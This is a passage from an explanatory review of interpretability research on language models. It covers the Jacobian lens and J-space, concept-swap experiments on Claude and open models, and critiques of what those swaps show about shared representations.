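The columns of $W^i$ and $W^j$ span the subspace in each context, and $Q$ is a rotation fitted on other concepts. The causal mediation score measures how far this moves the model from one answer towards the other:

$$\mathrm{CMA} = \left[\log \frac{P(\text{crepe})}{P(\text{ukulele})}\right]_{\text{after}} - \left[\log \frac{P(\text{crepe})}{P(\text{ukulele})}\right]_{\text{before}}$$

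The score peaked at 17.13 at layer 44, close to the result of a patch within a single context and far above that of a random subspace. In natural logarithms, this means that "crepe" became about 27 million times more likely relative to "ukulele". The increase can be this large because the model initially gives the right word a much higher probability. The score does not measure how often the new word became the top answer.

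Xu and colleagues also found that performance stayed nearly intact at most layers when they kept only the subspace. Removing it cut the probability of the right word by more than 60% at the most sensitive layers, but did not make the model fail completely. The effects were weaker in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 3B random subspaces often did as well or better.

These effects are strong, but the task is only a direct report. From the middle layers on, the final position may already hold the word the model is about to produce, so the patch could have carried the answer itself. The same is true of the researchers' similar results with antonyms and capitals.

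The rotation also makes this a more lenient test of sharing than the one for concept vectors. Two sets of vectors can match after a rotation even if they originally point in different directions, but a later layer that responds to one fixed direction would not respond to both sets. With 24 examples, the subspaces already overlapped substantially, so there may have been little misalignment for the rotation to correct.

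### One inference in prose, code and mathematics

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 18 reasoning concepts in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. One concept was modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". In the English version, the conclusion is that the ground is wet because it is raining. The mathematical version is $P \to Q,\ P \vdash Q$, and the Python version is a function that returns `q` if `p` is true.

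In five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, the activity correlated much more strongly with notation than with the concept. The rank correlation with notation was 0.43–0.53, while the correlation with the concept peaked at 0.10–0.20. To isolate the concept, Yuan and Su averaged the activity for each concept over all six forms and kept the ten directions along which these averages differed most. Along those directions, the correlation with the concept rose to 0.32–0.37, and the correlation with notation almost disappeared in most models.

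They then processed a concept in one notation, replaced part of the activity with activity from the same concept in another notation, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| Part replaced | Top-ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| Ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| Ten directions with the most overall variation | 60–74% |
| The whole vector | 44–56% |

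Yuan and Su's results show that concept information from one notation does little harm in another, which is weaker than their conclusion that the concept directions are causally sufficient for reasoning across notations. An intervention that does nothing would score 100% on their measure, which is why random directions do best. Removing the concept directions changed the model's output, so they have some influence, but removing five notation directions changed it more. To show that the model reasons with the concept information, the researchers would need to insert a different inference and see whether the model's conclusion changed.

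When Yuan and Su replaced the whole vector, patches from English preserved 65–73% of the top tokens in mathematical notation but only 16–22% in Python. They suggest the gap arises because prose and mathematics both state an inference, while code describes a procedure. It might also reflect what usually comes next in each format, since a Python function is followed by more code whatever it computes.

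All three studies find representations that stay stable under some change in the prompt, and both Yuan and Su and Opiełka and colleagues find that format can outweigh the concept. Their results differ on whether the stable part drives the answer. Xu and colleagues found that it carries most of what the model needs, whereas Opiełka and colleagues found that the most stable heads have little effect on their own. These results are compatible because Xu and colleagues never changed the format, and function vectors are also stable and effective within one format. The interventions also differ in size. Xu and colleagues' subspace has more than a thousand dimensions, so it can hold much that the output of a few heads leaves out.

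It is also unclear where in the network different notations begin to share a representation. Yuan and Su found the strongest concept signal in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 9 of 32 and place the shared representation in the middle layers. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern in the same model, with prose and symbolic logic closely aligned in early layers, less aligned in the middle, and more aligned again near the final layer. The two studies used different measures and materials, which may explain the conflict.

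Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tested more directly whether a model needs a specific subspace for logic. They asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B whether short arguments were valid, then searched for the smallest subspace that preserved the answers when they removed everything outside it. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one at layer 21 of Gemma. Removing only those dimensions reduced accuracy on logic to about chance but largely spared factual knowledge, working memory and multiplication. The result held for English phrasings not used in the search and for nonsense words, but they did not test code or mathematical notation. A single dimension can hold a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", and a probe could first decode the verdict around these layers, so the subspace may carry the result of the inference rather than its steps.

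The same doubt applies to a study of arithmetic. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found MLP neurons in Llama 3 models that contribute to arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. But both runs used the same numbers, and the neurons were in the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer, so the patch may just have copied the answer itself.

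## The Jacobian lens, the swap and the model's reports

A patch that replaces a whole vector, or a thousand dimensions of it, can transfer the answer as well as the concept. A narrower edit needs a direction for the concept alone, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, provides one for each token. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used it mostly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

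### From a small push to a list of words

Suppose a researcher makes a tiny change to the vector at one position in a middle layer. The later layers carry the change forward, so the final-layer vectors change too, both at that position and at the ones after it. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size. The Jacobian matrix records the proportions:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

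Here $t$ is the position of the change in layer $\ell$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final vector changes as the $j$-th number of the middle vector changes.

This matrix is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues took 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, from text similar to what models see in pretraining, and averaged over all of them:

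$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The researchers ran backpropagation, which traces an output back to whatever influenced it, once for each number in the final vector. Each run covers all positions together, which is faster than working through the pairs of positions one by one. On Sonnet 4.5, they stopped at the second-to-last layer by default because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.

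The outcome is one square matrix per layer, which stands in for everything the remaining layers do. To read an activation $h_\ell$, a researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual final steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The "norm" step rescales the vector. Multiplying the result by the matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token, gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list for that layer and position.

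The J-lens vectors are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. Each is a direction in the residual stream for a single token. Before rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its vector $v$ with the activation.

### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to name a concept and what that prompt requires the model to do with it. In "The capital of France is", a push towards France mostly makes "Paris" more likely. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts shrinks this effect, because few of them involve naming a capital. The average keeps effects that recur across many contexts, such as making the word "France" more likely now or later.

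The J-lens does not need much text. With as few as ten prompts, it recovered unspoken intermediate concepts better than two older lenses did.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give the average a statistical meaning. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final-layer vectors from the current position onwards, given the activity $h$ in a middle layer. If $h$ follows a normal distribution, then

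$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$ with the smallest average squared error, so in this ideal case no other fixed matrix would predict the model's later vectors better. Real activity isn't normally distributed, and the later layers aren't linear. Yan and colleagues measured the resulting errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that they shrank from the early layers towards the output.

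This may explain why J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues consider another explanation, that these layers do not yet contain anything the model could put into words. Their evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small minority of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect in the average. Some linked a position to its own output or to one close by, and others involved a few special positions that affected many later ones or drew on many earlier ones. The average therefore largely reflects effects on the next few words, although it nominally covers all later positions. Keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues built versions of the lens that counted only the present token or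 only later ones, and their main findings held up.

### How other lenses differ

The logit lens, an older and simpler method, applies the model's final steps directly to a middle layer, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. Researchers used it to see English words in the middle layers of Llama 2. It works well near the output, but earlier layers can represent the same information in different directions, which makes the readout gibberish.

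The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate map for each layer. It is trained to predict the model's eventual output, so it tends not to show the steps in between. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a question whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken middle step is "Mars". They number layers from 0 to 100 by depth.

| Lens | How it gets from a middle layer to the output | Readout on the Mars question |
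|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No correction | Word fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | A map trained to predict the final output | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| J-lens | The average Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The article *J-Space* reports a similar comparison on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top.

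The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and some abstract concepts may be spread over many tokens or missing. Other concepts have several tokens that each express them. In a commentary published alongside the one by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have their own token, while the model may reason with a single representation of dogs. Editing the direction for one of these tokens could leave much of the concept in place.

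### J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so the J-lens vectors can span the entire stream, which means any activation is a linear combination of them. Defining "J-space" as all such combinations would make it identical to the residual stream.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict J-space to weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. J-space is then no longer a linear subspace, because a linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each.

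Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of several thousand. Let the J-lens vectors be $v_s = (1, 0)$ and $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$, and allow only one at a time. J-space then consists of two rays from the origin, one through each vector. The sum $v_s + v_t = (1.6, 0.8)$ lies on neither ray, nor does $-v_s$. With 25 vectors at a time, J-space is the union of 25-dimensional cones, one for each possible choice of vectors.

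The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which the researchers approximate with a search algorithm. They chose about 25 vectors because, in a typical middle-layer case, adding more improved the fit less than adding random directions did. The component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, beyond what the random directions explain.

The rest of the activation is the non-J-space component. The two components share the same dimensions rather than occupying separate regions of the model. A combination of J-lens vectors could also reproduce the non-J-space component if it used enough vectors or allowed negative weights.

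### Exchanging two concepts

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues use a lens swap. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the source vector $v_s$ and the target vector $v_t$. The swap first works out how much of each vector the activation contains:

$$c = V^\dagger h$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the two amounts that together come closest to $h$. The swap then exchanges them:

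$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The function $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the swap. The part of $h$ orthogonal to both vectors does not change.

With the two vectors from the previous example and an activation $h = (3, 0.8)$, the amounts are $c = (2.4, 1)$, because

$$2.4\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 0.8)$$

Dot products would not have given these amounts. They come to 3 and 2.44, because the two vectors overlap and each dot product also picks up part of the other vector. Exchanging the amounts gives $\sigma(c) = (1, 2.4)$, so the new activation at $\alpha = 1$ is

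$$1\,(1, 0) + 2.4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.44, 1.92)$$

At $\alpha = 2$, the edit moves $h$ twice as far, to $(1.88, 3.04)$. The activation then contains −0.4 of the source and 3.8 of the target, although it never held more than 2.4 of either, so the edit no longer exchanges the two amounts. The activation is also about 15% longer than before, whereas the ordinary swap left its length unchanged. A result that appears only at double strength is therefore weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

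The size of the edit also depends on how much of the source concept the activation contains. If the activation contains similar amounts of both concepts, exchanging them changes very little. If it contains more of the target, the swap reduces the target and increases the source, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

### From soccer to rugby

Gurnee and colleagues first tried the swap on direct reports. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, countries or animals, and then name it in one word. They read the J-lens at the colon just before the answer. In the sport example, "Soccer" ranked highly there in a late layer, and the model answered "Soccer".

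Next, the researchers reran the same prompt and swapped the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" at every token position. The model answered "Rugby". In the larger experiment, they picked targets at random from the same category and left out any that were already among the model's ten most likely answers. Most targets moved close to the top of the model's ranked list of answers.

The swap is more informative than the reading. The J-lens usually ranked the ten candidate answers in each category in much the same order as the model's own probabilities did, and the match improved in later layers. But at the colon the model is about to answer, so this agreement may show only that the model was already preparing the next word. The swap does show that the direction influences the answer.

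In a separate experiment, the researchers added a concept's J-lens vector while the model was reading the user's message, and the model named the concept later, when the prompt called for a report. This makes it less likely that a J-lens vector simply forces the model to output its word immediately.

### Which part of a concept drives the report

These swaps used directions from the J-lens. The model's full representation of soccer may contain much more than these directions, and the rest of it might control the report just as well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors by another method. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded its activity just before it replied, and subtracted the average activity for 100 other concepts.

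They then split each concept vector into a J-space part, which was the best approximation they could find from 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance, as a median across concepts and middle layers. They repeated the category experiment with each part, after scaling the edits to the same size.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the target reached the top five answers |
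|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The experiment scaled the two parts to the same size, so these figures compare how strongly equal amounts of each affect the report, not how much each contributes at its natural size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the full vector's length, so it had to be enlarged much more than the remainder. The scaling is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in the experiment with injected concepts, the remainder produced few reports even when the researchers made it several times stronger.

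The measure is also fairly generous, since a word in the top five may not be the word the model outputs. The 88% is therefore not the rate at which the model changed its answer.

The remainder could have produced the 5% by affecting the report directly, or later layers could have detected rugby in the remainder and written the J-lens direction for "Rugby" back into the residual stream. To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues recorded how much of the relevant J-lens vectors the activations contained in an unedited run, then repeated the swap of the remainder while holding those amounts fixed at every position and layer. This clamp stopped the concept from re-entering J-space, and the effect fell to zero. They conclude that even this small effect had passed through J-space.

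The clamp may not show that the report depends on J-space. Near the end of the model, the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the vector the model uses to score "Rugby" as its next word. If the clamp also fixes the activation's component along that vector in the last layers, "Rugby" can hardly become more likely, however the information reached those layers. Clamping only the middle layers would be a better test.

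### The circularity objection

The J-lens identifies directions by their effect on words, so changing those directions should change which word the model says. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this at the start of their section on reports, writing that "by construction" they expect some relationship between the J-lens and what the model says.

The formula for the swap shows how close the relationship is. A swap adds $\alpha(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$ to the activation, where $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the amounts of the source and the target. A token's J-lens score, before rescaling, is the dot product of its vector with the activation. The swap therefore raises the target's score relative to the source's by

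$$\alpha\,(c_s - c_t)\,\lVert v_t - v_s \rVert^2$$

This is positive whenever the activation contains more of the source than of the target. In the worked example it equals 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, which takes the target from 0.56 behind the source to 0.56 ahead. In effect, the lens predicts before the experiment that the model will move from "Soccer" towards "Rugby".

The prediction can still fail because the J-lens describes the average effect of small changes in ordinary text, while a swap makes a large change in one particular prompt. The 88% success rate shows that the approximation is good enough to control the model's reports. This is a useful check on the J-lens, but it is little evidence about whether the model uses the same direction in other tasks.

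Erik Hoel, who works on theories of consciousness, takes the objection further in his essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He describes the J-lens as a measure of "smeared reportability", the model's tendency to report something, averaged over many contexts. Experimenters usually infer what a subject is conscious of from what the subject reports. If a theory also identifies consciousness with whatever the subject could report, its predictions can never conflict with the evidence, because both come from the same source. Hoel calls this "strict dependency" and argues that it makes a theory unfalsifiable.

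Hoel supports the argument with two admissions from the paper. The first is that the logit lens, which he considers an even more direct measure of reportability, captures much of the same structure. The second is that the boundary of the workspace is "somewhat post-hoc". Gurnee and colleagues exclude the last few layers, where the J-lens mostly shows the word the model is about to say, but they give no principled definition of the boundary. Hoel suggests that if reportability were all that mattered, there would be no reason to leave these layers out.

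Hoel mainly objects to inferring consciousness from reportability, and the experiments on shared concepts don't involve that inference. But he also doubts that the paper's other findings add much, because he thinks reportability almost has to involve reasoning and generalisation. This goes too far, because if a direction only makes a word more likely, an experiment on reasoning can fail even when every experiment on reports succeeds.

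Gurnee and colleagues answer the circularity objection in much the same way. They call it "less obvious" that the J-lens should also reveal the unspoken steps of a computation, and they test those steps separately. They also report that the J-lens was worse than both older lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network. Yet removing its directions disturbed the model's answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing the older lenses' directions. If the directions mattered only because they promote the next word, removing those of the lens that predicts that word best might be expected to disturb the answers most. The comparison is only suggestive, because the J-lens also covers words the model might say later.

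Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long raise a narrower concern: the J-lens selects directions that can have large effects inside the model, so it is less surprising that those directions turn out to be unusually influential. The directions could all promote future words but have little else in common, with each affecting the rest of the model by its own mechanism. The researchers still don't consider the overall finding trivial, because nobody could have assumed that these directions would also affect the model's reasoning.

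## One swap applied to many questions

Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changes the sport a model names, which is the kind of effect the J-lens is designed to find. It is less obvious that a swap should change an answer that depends on a concept without naming it. Two-step questions can test this. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. "Spider" is the bridge concept, a middle step that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

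### From eight legs to six

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave this question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found "spider" in the J-lens readout of the middle layers. They then swapped the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" at every token position, and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

The model produced "6" as the very next token, so it could not have written "ant" first and based its answer on that word. If the direction only made the word "ant" more likely, the model should still have answered "8", or output "ant" instead.

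Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step factual questions, each time picking the replacement at random from the same category as the bridge concept. A swap succeeded only if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The gap between Haiku and the larger models is only eight questions, too few to conclude much about the effect of model size. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

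The researchers also changed plans and decisions this way:

| Task | Swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | "fight" → "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of 小 ("small") in Chinese | "big", "bigger" → "long", "longer" | 大 ("big") | 长 ("long") |
| Choose A or B after a good result with A | "repeat" words → "switch" words | A | B |

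In the couplet, the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, well before the model wrote it. The swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it, so the model had used the planned rhyme to choose that word.

The Chinese example is weaker evidence of reasoning because the new answer directly reports the concept that the researchers swapped in, though in another language. It does show that English directions influence a Chinese answer.

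In the choice task, the model was told whether the last result had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat its previous choice. The reverse swap also worked, changing the model's choice from B to A after a bad result. Nanda finds this example particularly compelling. The J-lens showed the "repeat" or "switch" words at the full stop ending the user's message, where they don't help predict the next token, and the model's choice of letter depended on them.

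### From France to China in every question

Each of these examples tests one concept with one question. Gurnee and colleagues kept the swap fixed and varied the question to find out whether the model uses the same direction for several tasks. They exchanged the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China" at every token position in a band of middle layers, using prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

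The prompt names France, so it is no longer a bridge concept here, but the answers are still downstream effects. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, once "France" is active in J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

The full experiment had four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four concepts and four question templates. Each concept could replace any of the other three in its category, giving twelve ordered pairs per category. Testing those twelve pairs on each of the sixteen templates made 192 trials. As before, a trial succeeded only if the model ranked the answer for the new concept first.

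The swap succeeded in 76 trials, or 40%. At double strength it succeeded in 101, or 53%. The total hides large differences between the categories at normal strength:

| Category | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96, most of them months |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

The results for countries are close to what a shared representation would produce. The six failures affect at most six of the twelve pairs, so a single swap changed all four answers for at least half of the pairs. If the model used a separate representation of the country for each kind of question, the swap should have worked for some templates and regularly failed for others.

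When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the right answer for the original concept, and the answer for the new one often appeared lower in its ranking. Gurnee and colleagues think the swap pushed the activation in the right direction but not far enough. Doubling the swap's strength only partly supports this, because it added 25 successes when 116 trials had failed at normal strength. Successes that need double strength are also weaker evidence.

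The 192 trials are far from independent, because they reuse sixteen concepts. Each concept is removed in twelve trials and inserted in twelve others. A single poor J-lens vector could therefore affect half of the 48 trials in its category. A margin of error that treated the trials as 192 separate tests would be much too narrow. The overall rate of 40% also depends heavily on which categories the researchers chose. It would have been 88% with countries alone and zero with number words alone.

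The design also leaves out a useful control. In every trial, the swap removes the concept in the question, so the results don't show whether exchanging France and China would leave an answer about Germany unchanged. *JLence*, a small reproduction that runs open models on a single Mac, includes this check. In Qwen2.5-7B, the France-to-China swap changed the answers about France but left the probability of "Beijing" as Germany's capital at about 0.5%. In the larger Gemma-2-9b-it, the same swap raised that probability to 72%, so the edit had actually changed "European country" to "China". This can happen when the vectors for European countries overlap, because an activation about Germany then contains some of the France vector too. The reproduction shows that a swap can change all the expected answers without being specific to France, but it is too small, and its models too different from Claude,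 to predict what would happen in Sonnet 4.5.

### Why countries work and number words do not

Gurnee and colleagues found that most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap. They measured this with what they call workspace loading. For a concept $s$ with J-lens vector $v_s$, it is the average cosine similarity

$$\mathrm{loading}(s) = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{h \cdot v_s}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v_s \rVert}\right)$$

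taken over the position of the concept in the prompt and the position where the model gives its answer, with no swap in place. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest, and the loading of the original concept predicted well whether a swap would succeed.

Part of this relationship follows from how a swap works. If the activation contains hardly any "seven" to exchange for "three", the swap barely changes it, and doubling the strength only doubles a small change. A failed swap on a weakly loaded concept is therefore a poor test of whether tasks share that concept.

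The researchers offer two explanations for the swap's results with number words. The model may calculate with small whole numbers outside J-space, in which case the J-lens vectors play no part in these tasks. Or it may represent numbers in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words do not match. In that case, several tasks could still share one representation of "seven", and the swap would have missed it.

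A separate experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gives some support to the first explanation. The model had to solve "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" without writing down any steps. Swapping the J-lens vector of either intermediate result, 21 or 42, with that of another number changed the final answer. Swapping the vector for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, and swapping the one for 7 had a partial effect. So J-lens vectors for numbers can match the representations the model calculates with, at least for results it has worked out itself. The first addition seems to take place outside J-space.

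The same may not apply to the number words in the 192 trials. The sum uses numerals, and the researchers applied the swaps only in the upper half of the model's layers. By then, the model may already have processed the 4 and the 17.

The second explanation is also plausible, because a poor direction accounts for some failures elsewhere. The J-lens has no vector for "Tchaikovsky", only one for the fragment "tch". Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool, the template lens, to cover longer words. They averaged the model's activity at the end of passages that lead up to a given word, subtracted the average for all other words and corrected for correlations in the activity. In one test, the model had to work out Tchaikovsky's nationality from the titles of two of his ballets, and it answered "Russian". Swapping his template vector for Beethoven's changed the answer to "German", which swapping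 the fragment vectors could not do.

In a larger comparison of 112 concept pairs, J-lens swaps succeeded much less often for words of several tokens, while template swaps worked about equally well for words of any length. Where J-lens swaps failed and template swaps worked, the model did use the concept, but the researchers needed a better direction for it. Number words are usually single tokens, so their problem must have a different cause, but directions found another way could show whether the model uses a shared representation of them.

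### Whether the swap supplies the answer

A successful swap might not involve any reasoning about the new concept. The J-lens vector for "spider" could contain a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of the vector for "6":

$$v_{\text{spider}} = u_{\text{spider}} + \beta v_8, \qquad v_{\text{ant}} = u_{\text{ant}} + \beta v_6$$

Here the $u$ vectors stand for everything else about the two animals, and $\beta$ is the size of the hidden part. The swap pushes the activation along the difference between the two vectors, which is

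$$v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}} = (u_{\text{ant}} - u_{\text{spider}}) + \beta\,(v_6 - v_8)$$

The last term turns "8" into "6" directly. The model would not need to recall anything about ants.

For countries, the general "Frenchness" direction that Nanda considers would have a similar effect. France and Paris would then share a French component, to which the model adds a direction for countries or for capital cities:

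$$v_{\text{France}} = g_{\text{French}} + d_{\text{country}}, \qquad v_{\text{Paris}} = g_{\text{French}} + d_{\text{capital}}$$

If China and Beijing are related in the same way, then

$$v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}} = g_{\text{Chinese}} - g_{\text{French}} = v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}}$$

Swapping the countries would push the activation in exactly the same direction as swapping the capitals. Nanda also considers that the vectors for France and Paris may only be similar, in which case swapping one would have roughly the same effect as swapping the other.

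These explanations all predict that swapping the answers will start to work at about the same depth as swapping the bridge concepts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5 by applying both swaps to different ranges of layers. The bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This fits a model that first identifies the spider and later retrieves the number of legs. Nanda considers it good evidence against both the shared-component and similar-vector explanations.

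The result covers only the trials in which the swap had succeeded, and because it is a median, some questions may show no gap. The delay could also come partly from the lens. If J-lens vectors for answers such as "8" fit the model's representations poorly in the middle layers, an answer swap would start to work late even if the answer were already there. The result also does not hold for every model. Nanda found that answer swaps did as well as bridge swaps or better in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

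The depth test also used two-step questions, not the 192 trials with a fixed swap. More than half of the successes in those 192 trials came from countries, the category for which a shared component is most plausible. A general French component would produce the same results, because replacing it with a Chinese one would turn "Paris" into "Beijing", "French" into "Chinese" and "Europe" into "Asia". The tasks would still share part of a representation, but the model would be combining a nationality with a type of answer, which is simpler than looking up separate facts about a country.

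The arithmetic prompt is harder to explain in this way. Its correct answer is 49, reached through 21 and 42. The researchers inserted the same number, 63, at two different stages of the calculation, and in a third test replaced the operation:

| Swap | What remains to be calculated | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

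The result depended on which number the vector for 63 replaced, as expected if later steps calculate with whatever value they receive. If the vector simply contained an answer, it should have pushed the model towards the same answer both times. This is the study's clearest case of a model computing with a swapped concept, although it is a single sum.

Tests on Opus 4.5 with the same sum support the order of the steps. On a scale where 100 is the last layer, 21 reached the top of the J-lens readout at around layer 71 and 42 about eight layers later, while 49 did so only in the final layers. To change each value without using the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity over many prompts with the same intermediate result, such as 21, did the same for another value, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, and changing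 the 42 only around layer 79. Nanda points out that agreement between two methods rules out many ways the result could be spurious. He adds that the steps may be less sharply separated than they look, because the researchers examined only some of the layers.

### Which part of the bridge concept matters

A J-lens vector is only one way to represent a bridge concept, and other parts of the model's activity might affect the answer just as much. For comparison, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each bridge concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that hinted at the country in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the bridge concepts. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common, as it did across languages in the translation experiments.

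They split each probe into a J-space part, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped each part separately in 90 two-step questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new concept's answer came out on top |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the probes | 61% |
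| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder, with the original concept's J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part worked as well as the J-lens vectors, even though it came from the model's average activity on a variety of questions. This suggests that the directions found with the lens are part of how the model represents China, whatever the question.

The remainder had a larger effect here than in the experiment on reports. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-space amounts fixed. Later layers had apparently detected the new concept in the remainder and written it into J-space, where the rest of the calculation used it.

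Holding these amounts fixed is more informative here than it was for reports, where it may only have kept the model from saying the new word. In a question about a capital, the researchers fixed vectors that represent China, while the answer was a different word, "Beijing". But the 25 vectors that approximate the China probe could include some for closely related words, possibly even "Beijing". Fixing them would then also suppress the answer, and swapping them would partly supply it.

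A successful swap does not prove that the model needs the J-lens direction to answer the question. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts, such as the capital of France, among the abilities that do not involve J-space. Yet swapping one country for another changed the model's answers about such facts in 42 of 48 trials. Both findings can hold if the model has more than one way to recall the capital. Without the France direction, it could still recall "Paris" from other information at the word "France", but a strong China direction could override that information. The country trials therefore show that the model can use the same direction to answer several kinds of question, but not how much it relies on that direction without intervention.

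## Naming a language, using it and writing in it

Every prompt in the country trials was a question about a country, but a model can also use a fact without being asked about it. To continue a Spanish passage, it has to choose Spanish words, but it doesn't have to name the language or infer anything from it. If writing in Spanish and naming Spanish depend on the same direction, a swap should change both.

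### One passage, four tasks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test of this with short passages whose language is obvious but never stated. The researchers gave the model each passage with one of four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether it switches languages partway through. For the last task, they inserted a sentence in another language. They then exchanged the J-lens vectors for the passage's language and an alternative, but only at the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and French as the alternative, the model answered as follows:

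| Task | Without the swap | With the swap | Over eight passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" | Followed the swap in essentially every trial |
| Infer something from it: a famous author, the word for "hello", the currency before the euro | "García Márquez", "Hola", "Peseta" | "Hugo", "Bonjour", "Franc" | Followed the swap in essentially every trial |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish | Largely unaffected |
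| Detect an inserted French sentence | "Yes" | "Yes" | Largely unaffected |

The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks, so "Spanish" was about as readable when the swap had no effect as when it changed the answer. With only eight passages, though, even a perfect record is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%.

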